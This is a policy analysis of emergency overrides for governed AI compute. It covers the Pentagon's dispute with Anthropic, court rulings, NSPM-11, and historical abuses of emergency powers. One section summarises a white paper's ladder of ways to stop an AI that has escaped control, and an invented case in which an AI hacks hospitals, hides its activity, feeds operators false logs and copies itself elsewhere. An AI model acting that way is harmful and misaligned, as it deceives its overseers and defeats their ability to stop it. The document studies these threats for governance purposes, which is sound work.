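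No such agreement appears to have become public by November 2026. The closest step since then is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for ensuring "adequate access to advanced computing resources" for the military and the intelligence agencies. The roadmap was to include new high-security AI computing facilities, if Congress provided the money. The memorandum does not mention priority over other customers in an emergency.

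An agreement between the Pentagon and a cloud company settles who gets to use the compute first, but it cannot bind keyholders who are not parties to it. The government could avoid keyholders altogether by commissioning its own facilities and filling them with chips that have no locks. An agreement to govern compute would therefore have to cover the government's own data centres. Otherwise, the government would have less need of an override.

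### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest thing to a real test of these powers began as a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The National Law Review describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on classified government networks. Anthropic did not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses".

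In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to suppose that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. Would the company refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons? According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. Albergotti published two accounts of the exchange.

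An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false". He said every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Sources familiar with the company's view told Albergotti that it had offered an exception for missile defence, and Amodei repeated in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

Both accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute. Publishing the drafts could settle whether Anthropic offered the exception, but not what Amodei said in the meeting. The accounts could also both be partly true, because a company can offer an exception in writing while its chief executive answers a question about it clumsily. Officials could use the story without settling which account was right, because it describes what a military would fear most from keyholders, which is having to phone an outside party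 while missiles are in the air. No such call would be quick enough, but an exception written into the contract beforehand would make it unnecessary.

Relations got worse in January 2026. Anthropic was working with the software company Palantir when American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir how Claude had been used in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it expressed concern.

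### From ultimatum to exclusion

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". A senior official told Albergotti that if the company refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would use the Defense Production Act to compel it and would also label it a supply chain risk. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would force Claude into military systems and the second would ban it from them. The official defended the demand by saying "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and added that the Pentagon had to follow American law whatever Anthropic's policy was.

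Anthropic refused, and the government chose the ban. Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review reports that he found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, that national security required removing it, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found an "urgent national security interest" that called for immediate action. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

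The finding of urgency let the Pentagon act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. Hegseth, who made the finding, was also a party to the dispute. He could cite the coming war with Iran as a reason for urgency, but a 180-day deadline is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. The deadline may have been that long because engineers cannot remove a model from many military systems overnight. Or officials may not have considered Claude an immediate danger and wanted the legal advantages of urgency.

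### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, District Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in an early ruling on 26 March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to block the designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

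Lin issued her main ruling on 27 August. The statute at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that definition, and set the designation aside. She called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim" in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

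Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position. He agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review just by invoking "national security". But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses of it. He argued that a company may refuse the government's business, but that the military must be able to make demands of a supplier its missions depend on.

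In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 Act, unlike the statute in California, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude, in the plain meaning of the word, when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter.

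MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses one system at a time. It rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's public statements.

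Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor whose terms the Pentagon dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Both rulings can stand because they interpret different statutes, and the military ban remains in force. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wider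 importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, the exclusion had lasted more than eight months without a final judgment.

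### From one company to several keyholders

Anthropic was a single company that set standing limits on what its model could do. It held no share of a cryptographic key and did not decide on each request, as a keyholder would. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to provide its model Grok for classified work, and other leading companies were close to similar deals, according to the official who spoke to Albergotti. A ministry can replace an AI supplier, but if its chips are locked, it needs signatures from those particular keyholders or different chips.

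Banning a keyholder from government contracts does not unlock anything, and if the ban removed it from the system, the threshold would be harder to reach. But the threat of a ban could work very well. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A cloud company or an auditing firm that held one of seven keys might sign a doubtful request rather than lose its federal customers, and with a 4-of-7 threshold, the government would need only four keyholders to do the same. Keyholders with little government business would be harder to pressure.

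The majority's reading of the 2018 Act could also apply to keyholders directly. The National Law Review points out that under this reading the government could designate an ordinary software supplier because it can cut off access when a customer does not pay. A keyholder's purpose is to be able to deny access, so if the ruling stands, the Pentagon might not have to show that a commercial keyholder had refused anything before designating it.

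The dispute also raises the question of who should have the right to refuse. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Amodei accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions, and says that his exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Albergotti cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive should not be haggling over such terms, because setting them is Congress's job. Keyholders appointed under a statute would be in a stronger position than Anthropic was, because the legislature would have given them a public power that a defence secretary could not remove by ending a contract.

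### NSPM-11 and its waivers

While the lawsuits continued, the White House turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 directs agencies to use contracts or other effective means to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions, prevent its use, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

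Taken literally, this would bar any company from holding a key to the chips that run military AI, because even a company that never refused would still have the capability to prevent use. The wording would not obviously exclude a court, a committee of Congress or an allied government, since none of them is a commercial entity or an adversary. But the same administration seems very unlikely to welcome them as keyholders, and the memorandum repeatedly emphasizes the chain of command.

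As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that most observers saw this as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency head may waive the rule where national security requires it, for reasons such as operational need, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. Each waiver must have a fixed length of at most one year, and the agency head must report it personally and in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

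The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was already using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, a likely candidate for a waiver. Breaking Defense reports that the memorandum allows one. The government had called Anthropic a security risk three months earlier, but it had an exception ready because it needed the product. The waiver has a time limit, a named official and a written record, which an override of keyholder control would also need. But all the reports go to the White House, and nobody outside the executive branch has to see them.

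A memorandum of this kind is a president's instruction to his own officials. A later president could withdraw it, just as NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It also cannot override a statute, so section 2(c) would not remove keyholders created by Congress. The section does indicate how a government that had not agreed to keyholders would respond to the idea.

### How fast existing powers work

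A week after signing NSPM-11, the administration used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic, with much quicker results. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model. The government claimed that a trusted partner had got past a model's safeguards in a way that could produce a cyber weapon, but the facts remain in dispute. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

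The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) reports that the shutdown came without warning while hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and about 100 vetted American institutions regained access to Mythos 5.

According to Small Wars Journal, it is unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export." The order still worked quickly because it went to one company that could be found and that complied. If ordered to sign, a commercial keyholder in the same country might also obey at once and leave the legal questions for later. Anthropic's refusal in February shows that companies do not always give in, although it was refusing a demand to change a contract, not a direct order from a regulator like the one it received in June.

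Cutting off an AI system's electricity would be much slower. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 28 October 2026), concludes that neither US federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut grid power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the AI could have copied itself elsewhere.

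The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that no human knows about |
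| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | Operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force others to cut the network links | Internet and data-centre companies | Many companies must act, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI moves abroad |

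In one invented case, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version or the hardware. If the firms involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut down the AI is through the courts. Even with a court order, cutting the power is a weak backup, because on-site generators kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

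This evidence applies only partly to overrides, because the white paper is about stopping computation and an override is for starting it. Governed compute would make stopping easier. In the invented case, officials would not need to cut the electricity if four of the seven keyholders refused to renew the licence, although the AI could keep running until the old licence expired. But the white paper also finds that existing proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out the decision. An override law might similarly name the official who can bypass the keyholders without providing any technical means to make the chips accept the order.

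Colgan and colleagues also limit their argument to emergencies of moderate size. They expect officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. The same is probably true of keyholders, so the lack of a legal power would restrain a government least in the emergencies that frightened it most.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) finds a similar gap in infrastructure, arguing that no law in force is addressed to the companies that provide computing power, host models or carry an AI agent's requests. The European Union's AI Act calls for providers to design certain systems so they can halt safely, but no authority can order a running system to halt. The article proposes emergency legislation that would let a regulator order these companies to interrupt a specific activity, with prompt review for anyone affected.

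Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order power plants to generate electricity in an emergency. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has issued more than 40 orders and extensions under this power since May 2025 to delay the retirement of power plants. The D.C. Circuit struck down an order that kept a Michigan coal plant open, holding that the power is a last resort for immediate threats to the grid and does not cover long-term planning. The same court deferred to the Pentagon on urgency, but it examined this claimed emergency closely. Keyholders who challenged a false emergency in court could therefore win, but perhaps only long after the computation had finished.

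### The United Kingdom

British ministers have a broader emergency power, but Parliament controls it more tightly. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations when war, terrorism or a serious threat to human welfare or the environment calls for urgent measures that existing law cannot reliably provide. The regulations can authorise the requisition of property, with or without compensation, and can do most things that an Act of Parliament could do. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. No government is known to have used this power, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

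Such regulations could probably require a keyholder in Britain to sign. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, which a determined keyholder might accept. A keyholder in another country could ignore them.

Some members of Parliament nevertheless want an explicit power over AI. Computer Weekly reports that in May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Like the American proposals for an AI "kill switch", the amendment is about shutting systems down, so a minister who wanted to run governed compute against the keyholders' wishes would still have to rely on the 2004 Act and on keyholders within reach of a British court.

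## How often do emergency powers become the route to a power grab?

The most serious objection to an override is that a leader could use it to seize power. The best evidence comes from emergency clauses in national constitutions, which, like an override, let one person or a few people act without approvals that are normally required. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024), nine out of ten constitutions contain such a clause, and governments in at least 137 countries have declared an emergency since 1985.

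Leaders in Germany, the Philippines and India used emergency clauses to rule without effective opposition, and a South Korean president tried to in 2024. These cases are well known because so much went wrong, so we can use them to study how checks fail but not to estimate reliably how often they do.

### Germany, 1933

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take any measures needed to restore public order, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could cancel those measures by a majority vote. President Friedrich Ebert used the article well over a hundred times between 1919 and 1925, sometimes against armed uprisings, and Germany remained a democracy.

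The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. The Reichstag voted to cancel a decree on the budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it under another article of the constitution and issued much the same decree again. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued some sixty emergency decrees.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On the night of 27 February, a fire gutted the Reichstag, and police arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. Most historians think he acted alone, though some dispute it. The government claimed the fire was the signal for a communist uprising, but nobody has found good evidence of one. The next day, President Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree at the cabinet's request. It suspended personal liberty, freedom of speech and the privacy of letters and telephone calls,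 and allowed the national government to take over the powers of the federal states. Police arrested thousands of communists within weeks.

The Reichstag could not cancel the decree because Hindenburg had dissolved it again on 1 February. The newly elected Reichstag met in March with its communist members in prison or in hiding, and voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

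Under Article 48, the president could dissolve the legislature that was supposed to check his emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* found that only 15% of emergency provisions in 2017 explicitly ruled out dissolving the legislature during an emergency. An override of keyholder control would have the same weakness if the official who invoked it could also suspend or replace the keyholders.

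### The Philippines, 1972

The Philippine constitution of 1935 let the president declare martial law in an invasion, insurrection or rebellion, or when one was imminent. He needed nobody's approval, and martial law had no time limit. The same constitution required President Ferdinand Marcos to leave office in December 1973, after eight years.

Marcos announced martial law in the Philippines on 23 September 1972. He could cite two real threats, a communist guerrilla war that had begun in 1969 and growing violence in the Muslim south, but neither was close to overthrowing the state. The government also cited an attack the previous evening on defence secretary Juan Ponce Enrile's car, in which Enrile was unhurt. Marcos dated his proclamation 21 September, the day before the attack. In 1986, after turning against Marcos, Enrile said the attack had been faked, but he later took this back.

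Soldiers arrested opposition leaders and closed Congress and the newspapers. Marcos then put a new constitution to citizens' assemblies, many of which voted by a show of hands. In March 1973, most of the Supreme Court's judges thought the vote had not met the legal requirements, but the court let the new constitution stand. By then Marcos had ruled under martial law for six months, and the judges would have needed his army to enforce a ruling against him. He held power until an uprising backed by part of the army drove him out in 1986.

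### India, 1975 to 1977

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking election law and barred her from elected office for six years. Opposition leaders, who had been organising mass protests for months, demanded that she resign. Late on 25 June, at her request, President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". The protests and strikes were real, but the country had coped with worse, and the timing suggests that the court's judgment was the main reason for the emergency.

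The declaration allowed the government to censor the press and hold people without trial. Over the next 21 months, the government detained more than 110,000 people, according to an official inquiry.

India had more checks on paper than the Philippines. The president had to sign, the cabinet was supposed to advise him, and Parliament had to approve the emergency within two months. President Ahmed signed the same night. The cabinet heard about the emergency the next morning, after the arrests, and agreed to it. Parliament approved it in July with many opposition members in jail, and later postponed the election due in 1976. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment while the emergency lasted.

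Voters ended India's Emergency. Indira Gandhi called an election in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost both her majority and her own seat. Parliament then narrowed the constitution's emergency clause, replacing "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion".

Ahmed, the ministers and most members of Parliament owed their positions to Gandhi or her party, so requiring their separate approvals did little to check her. A 4-of-7 threshold would be just as weak if the government had appointed four of the keyholders and could dismiss them.

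### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. South Korea's constitution permits martial law when war or a comparable emergency makes the army necessary to keep order. The government can then restrict speech and assembly and bypass the usual rules on warrants. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence* reports that Yoon said he had to root out "anti-state forces" and counter threats from North Korea. South Korea was not at war, and the Constitutional Court later found that he had no legal grounds for the declaration.

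The law required Yoon to consult his cabinet first. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes how he evaded this requirement. He called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several of them testified that he simply told them his decision. He left out nine others or notified them too late. He falsified the official proclamation to hide the lack of proper consultation, and later destroyed it.

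The next check worked. The president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Soldiers and police blockaded the building, but 190 of the 300 members got in and voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after the broadcast. The cabinet lifted it before dawn, about six hours after it began. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several military commanders also refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse.

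Yoon also seems to have tried to create the emergency he needed. In October 2024 the military flew drones into North Korea, which Yoon's lawyers say was a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons the North had sent south. The Seoul High Court ruled on 4 December 2026 that the flights were meant to provoke the North and provide a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23.

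A leader who commands the armed forces can make a foreign attack more likely, so such an attack is a risky trigger for letting a government override the keyholders, even though it seems a natural one. Checking that an attack had really happened would not have exposed the plan.

Yoon's most serious conviction is still under appeal. The Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life imprisonment on 19 February 2026 for leading a rebellion. It found that he had illegally used troops and police to try to take over the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable period", according to Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean*. His lawyers say he wanted to alert the public to an opposition that was paralysing the state. Prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty, though South Korea has not executed anyone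 since 1997. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, citing the Korea Herald, gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal ruling.

Former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol's seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest became final in July 2026. Courts have also punished ministers who went along with him. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that former prime minister Han Duck-soo was sentenced to 15 years. In October an appeal court reduced the former justice minister's 25-year sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part, reasoning that someone with his legal career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional.

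Penalties like these might make an official hesitate to help with a false invocation, but they would do less to deter a leader who expects to win. Korean courts could try Yoon because his attempt had failed, while Marcos remained president for more than 13 years after declaring martial law.

### What larger samples show

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a country was 75% more likely to become less democratic while a state of emergency was in force. This is a relative increase, so a democracy with a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, for example, would have a 7% chance under an emergency.

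The size of the effect is uncertain. The first edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries over the same years but put the increase at 59%. Erosion is also much broader than a power grab, since a government can weaken democracy without anyone seizing control of the state.

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt have studied how constitutions regulate emergencies and how governments then behave. They built an index of emergency powers from 351 past and present constitutions, using six components. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare it, who must approve it and how broad the permitted reasons are. The other three measure what powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or censoring the press and taking property. A score of 0 means the tightest limits and 1 means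 no effective limits.

The constitutions of democracies and autocracies both score 0.31 on average, so the written rules are a poor guide to whether a government will respect them. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, far above the average autocracy. In 2017, 81% of emergency constitutions gave the head of state the right to declare an emergency, up from 59% in 1950. Only 56% required someone else to approve the declaration.

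*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 unlawful emergencies among 853 declarations, or about 13%. It counts an emergency as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept it going beyond the permitted time. The paper found that unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies, and more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

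The 13% figure doesn't measure how often emergencies lead to power grabs, because it includes governments that merely missed a deadline and could leave out some of the worst cases. A leader can follow the constitution's procedures and still abuse emergency powers. Hindenburg had the authority to sign the Reichstag Fire Decree, and India's Parliament approved Indira Gandhi's emergency on time. Nobody appears to have counted power grabs directly. The share of emergencies that lead to one is probably well below 13%, given how many declarations concern floods, epidemics and riots, but this is a guess.

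They found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, which should worry anyone who hopes to solve the problem by adding approvers. Perhaps more requirements give a government more rules to break, or leaders who expect a refusal may skip the step, as Yoon did with nine of his ministers. Governments might bypass keyholders in the same way, so a system with many keyholders would need hardware that stops running without their approval.

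The pattern was different during the pandemic, when 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency at once by early May 2020. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies than in autocracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those whose constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency. Democracies may have stricter rules to break, and an autocrat can often close shops and streets without declaring an emergency, which could explain the surprising result for the rule of law. The findings at least show that false or excessive use of an override need not come from a would-be dictator, since a frightened government that means well may also go too far.

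### What correlation cannot settle

Leaders who already intend to dismantle democracy have a reason to declare emergencies. If they would have succeeded anyway, the emergency is a sign of their plans and adds no danger. A few such leaders would be enough to produce Lührmann and Rooney's result. Suppose again that 4% of democracies erode in an ordinary year, and that declaring an emergency has no effect. If about three in every hundred emergencies came from leaders who were going to dismantle democracy regardless, the rate under emergencies would be about 7%, which would account for the whole 75% increase.

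Crises can also damage democracy directly. A war or a coup attempt may frighten voters into accepting a strongman whether or not anyone declares an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney allowed for this in their first edition, where they compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a democracy's serious illness and may also worsen it.

Turkey shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Part of the army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan in July 2016, so the threat was real, but Erdogan had already been gathering power for years. Under the emergency that followed, he dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to strengthen the presidency. He might have attempted much of this without an emergency, but he would probably have moved more slowly and met more resistance.

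Bjørnskov and Voigt analyse natural disasters separately because governments do not cause them, which makes them a cleaner test. Leaders can still exploit a disaster. When a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic soon after Rafael Trujillo became president in 1930, he used it to seize bank accounts, raise emergency taxes and impose martial law, and he went on to rule for three decades.

Recovery times after emergencies provide somewhat better evidence. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) examined 850 emergencies and measured how quickly institutions and civil liberties returned to their earlier level. A fair share of countries recovered very fast. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. Most countries write these clauses long before the crisis, so a leader's plans for that crisis cannot explain the difference.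 But countries that accept generous emergency clauses may have weaker institutions to begin with, so the clauses may still not be the cause.

Case studies cannot answer this question either. The Israel Democracy Institute compared five stable democracies that later became more autocratic. It found that leaders used formal emergency powers, other powers that worked in much the same way, and talk of urgency to justify ordinary measures. Because all five countries had declined, the comparison helps explain how emergencies can harm a democracy but cannot show how often they do.

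How much risk an override adds depends on whether a determined leader could seize power just as easily without it. The four leaders above seem to have seen some value in the legal route. Marcos held his citizens' assemblies, Gandhi went to Parliament, Hitler sought a two-thirds vote, and Yoon falsified a document to make it look as if he had followed the procedure. They presumably took this trouble because soldiers, judges and officials obey more readily when an order looks lawful. Removing the legal route would not have stopped all four, but it would have made people's cooperation harder to get.

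### The case for trusting the executive

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that fears of emergency power are exaggerated. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments have to trade some liberty for security in an emergency, and that the executive is best placed to decide how much because it has intelligence reports and can act faster than judges and legislators, who also know less. They see no good reason to think that officials make worse trade-offs in emergencies than at other times, or that emergency powers must keep growing from one crisis to the next. They conclude that courts should largely defer to the executive until the danger has passed.

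*The Executive Unbound* (2010) extends the argument, claiming that legal limits do little to restrain a modern president because legislators cannot foresee the next crisis, so they either write vague laws or grant broad powers after it has begun. Posner and Vermeule think that elections and public opinion provide most of the restraint, and that wealthy democracies with educated populations very rarely become dictatorships, whatever their constitutions say. They would probably regard keyholders as another set of slow and poorly informed judges.

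Many emergencies end without a power grab. Canada's government declared one on 14 February 2022 to clear truck blockades in Ottawa and at border crossings, and ended it nine days later. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had not met the legal conditions for declaring it, but nobody used it to stay in power. When Donald Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, Lührmann and Rooney warned in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that it carried real risks, though they considered American democracy much more robust than Turkey's. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Trump then lost the 2020 election, and Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day as president.

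There is also little proof that legal safeguards prevent the abuse of emergency powers. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, notes that Mexico has declared only one state of emergency under its 1917 constitution, in 1942, while other countries have lived under almost permanent emergencies despite safeguards.

South Korea fits part of Posner and Vermeule's argument. It is a rich democracy, and Yoon's attempt collapsed within hours, partly because crowds gathered outside the Assembly and soldiers were reluctant to use force. But the constitution also helped, by letting lawmakers end martial law with a single majority vote. They knew exactly what they had to do that night, and soldiers and ministers knew whose order to follow afterwards. Without that rule, Yoon could have treated the vote as advisory.

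Posner and Vermeule's argument is strongest for small, reversible decisions under time pressure, such as giving investigators more compute during a cyberattack. It is weaker for decisions that could remove the political limits they rely on. Unlike a mistaken road closure, sole control over very capable AI might make the next election harder for opponents to win.

### What would be different with AI compute

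An emergency clause gives a leader legal authority that other people still have to act on. Yoon could order troops to the Assembly, but he could not make them shoot. An override of keyholder control would give its user both legal authority and the means to use it. Once the chips accepted the override, a ministry could put thousands of copies of a model to work on surveillance, hacking or military planning without persuading thousands of officials to take part.

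Forethought warns that replacing soldiers and officials with AI would leave fewer people to refuse an unlawful order, which could weaken the checks that worked in South Korea. Leaders today also need a large human bureaucracy, which creates delays and records and gives many people a chance to object. Forethought adds that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a leader might need to automate only part of an army. AI could also help such a leader find gaps in constitutional safeguards, possibly including the rules of the override itself.

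Someone attempting a power grab might also have less need to look lawful. A chip of the kind Petrie describes checks only whether a signature is valid, not whether an order is constitutional, as a soldier might. Developers could train AI models to refuse unlawful orders, which Forethought supports, but whoever controls the chips may be able to retrain those models or run others.

An override could also be much safer than martial law. It could unlock a fixed amount of compute for one task without restricting courts, newspapers or elections. Data centre staff could still refuse to help, and chips can keep exact records of use. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they often write out their reasoning and leave records that other systems can search. With today's AI, a leader who seized a data centre would still need police and soldiers to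 arrest anyone. The danger grows as models become more capable and governments let them replace more people.

Speed and permanence are harder to deal with. The Korean Assembly ended martial law in hours, and the soldiers went back to their barracks. If a president had used an override to train a new model, the Assembly could have voted to stop the chips, but by then officials might have copied the finished model to machines outside the system, and the vote could not have recovered it.

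## What has happened where systems have break-glass access?

Hospitals, police agencies and blockchain projects already let people skip the usual approval in an emergency. These exceptions have failed in three ways. The first is routine use, where people entitled to an exception use it for ordinary work. The second is impersonation, where an outsider pretends to be one of those people. The third is capture, where someone gains real control of the exception, for example by acquiring enough votes or keys, and uses it for their own ends. These failures need different remedies, because better identity checks can stop an impostor but not an official who is entitled to the exception and uses it every day.

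### Hospital records in Norway

Hospitals normally let staff open only the electronic records they need for their own patients. But treatment is hard to predict, and Røstad (2009) argues in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* that clinicians must be able to bypass these limits in an emergency. Unlike most safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling, hospitals allow access when in doubt, because a doctor who cannot see a patient's allergies may prescribe a drug that kills the patient.

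Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of one hospital record system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. They found that staff used exceptional access too often and too widely for it to count as exceptional. They also considered it infeasible to search the log for misuse, because the log was so large and the reasons staff gave were so uninformative.

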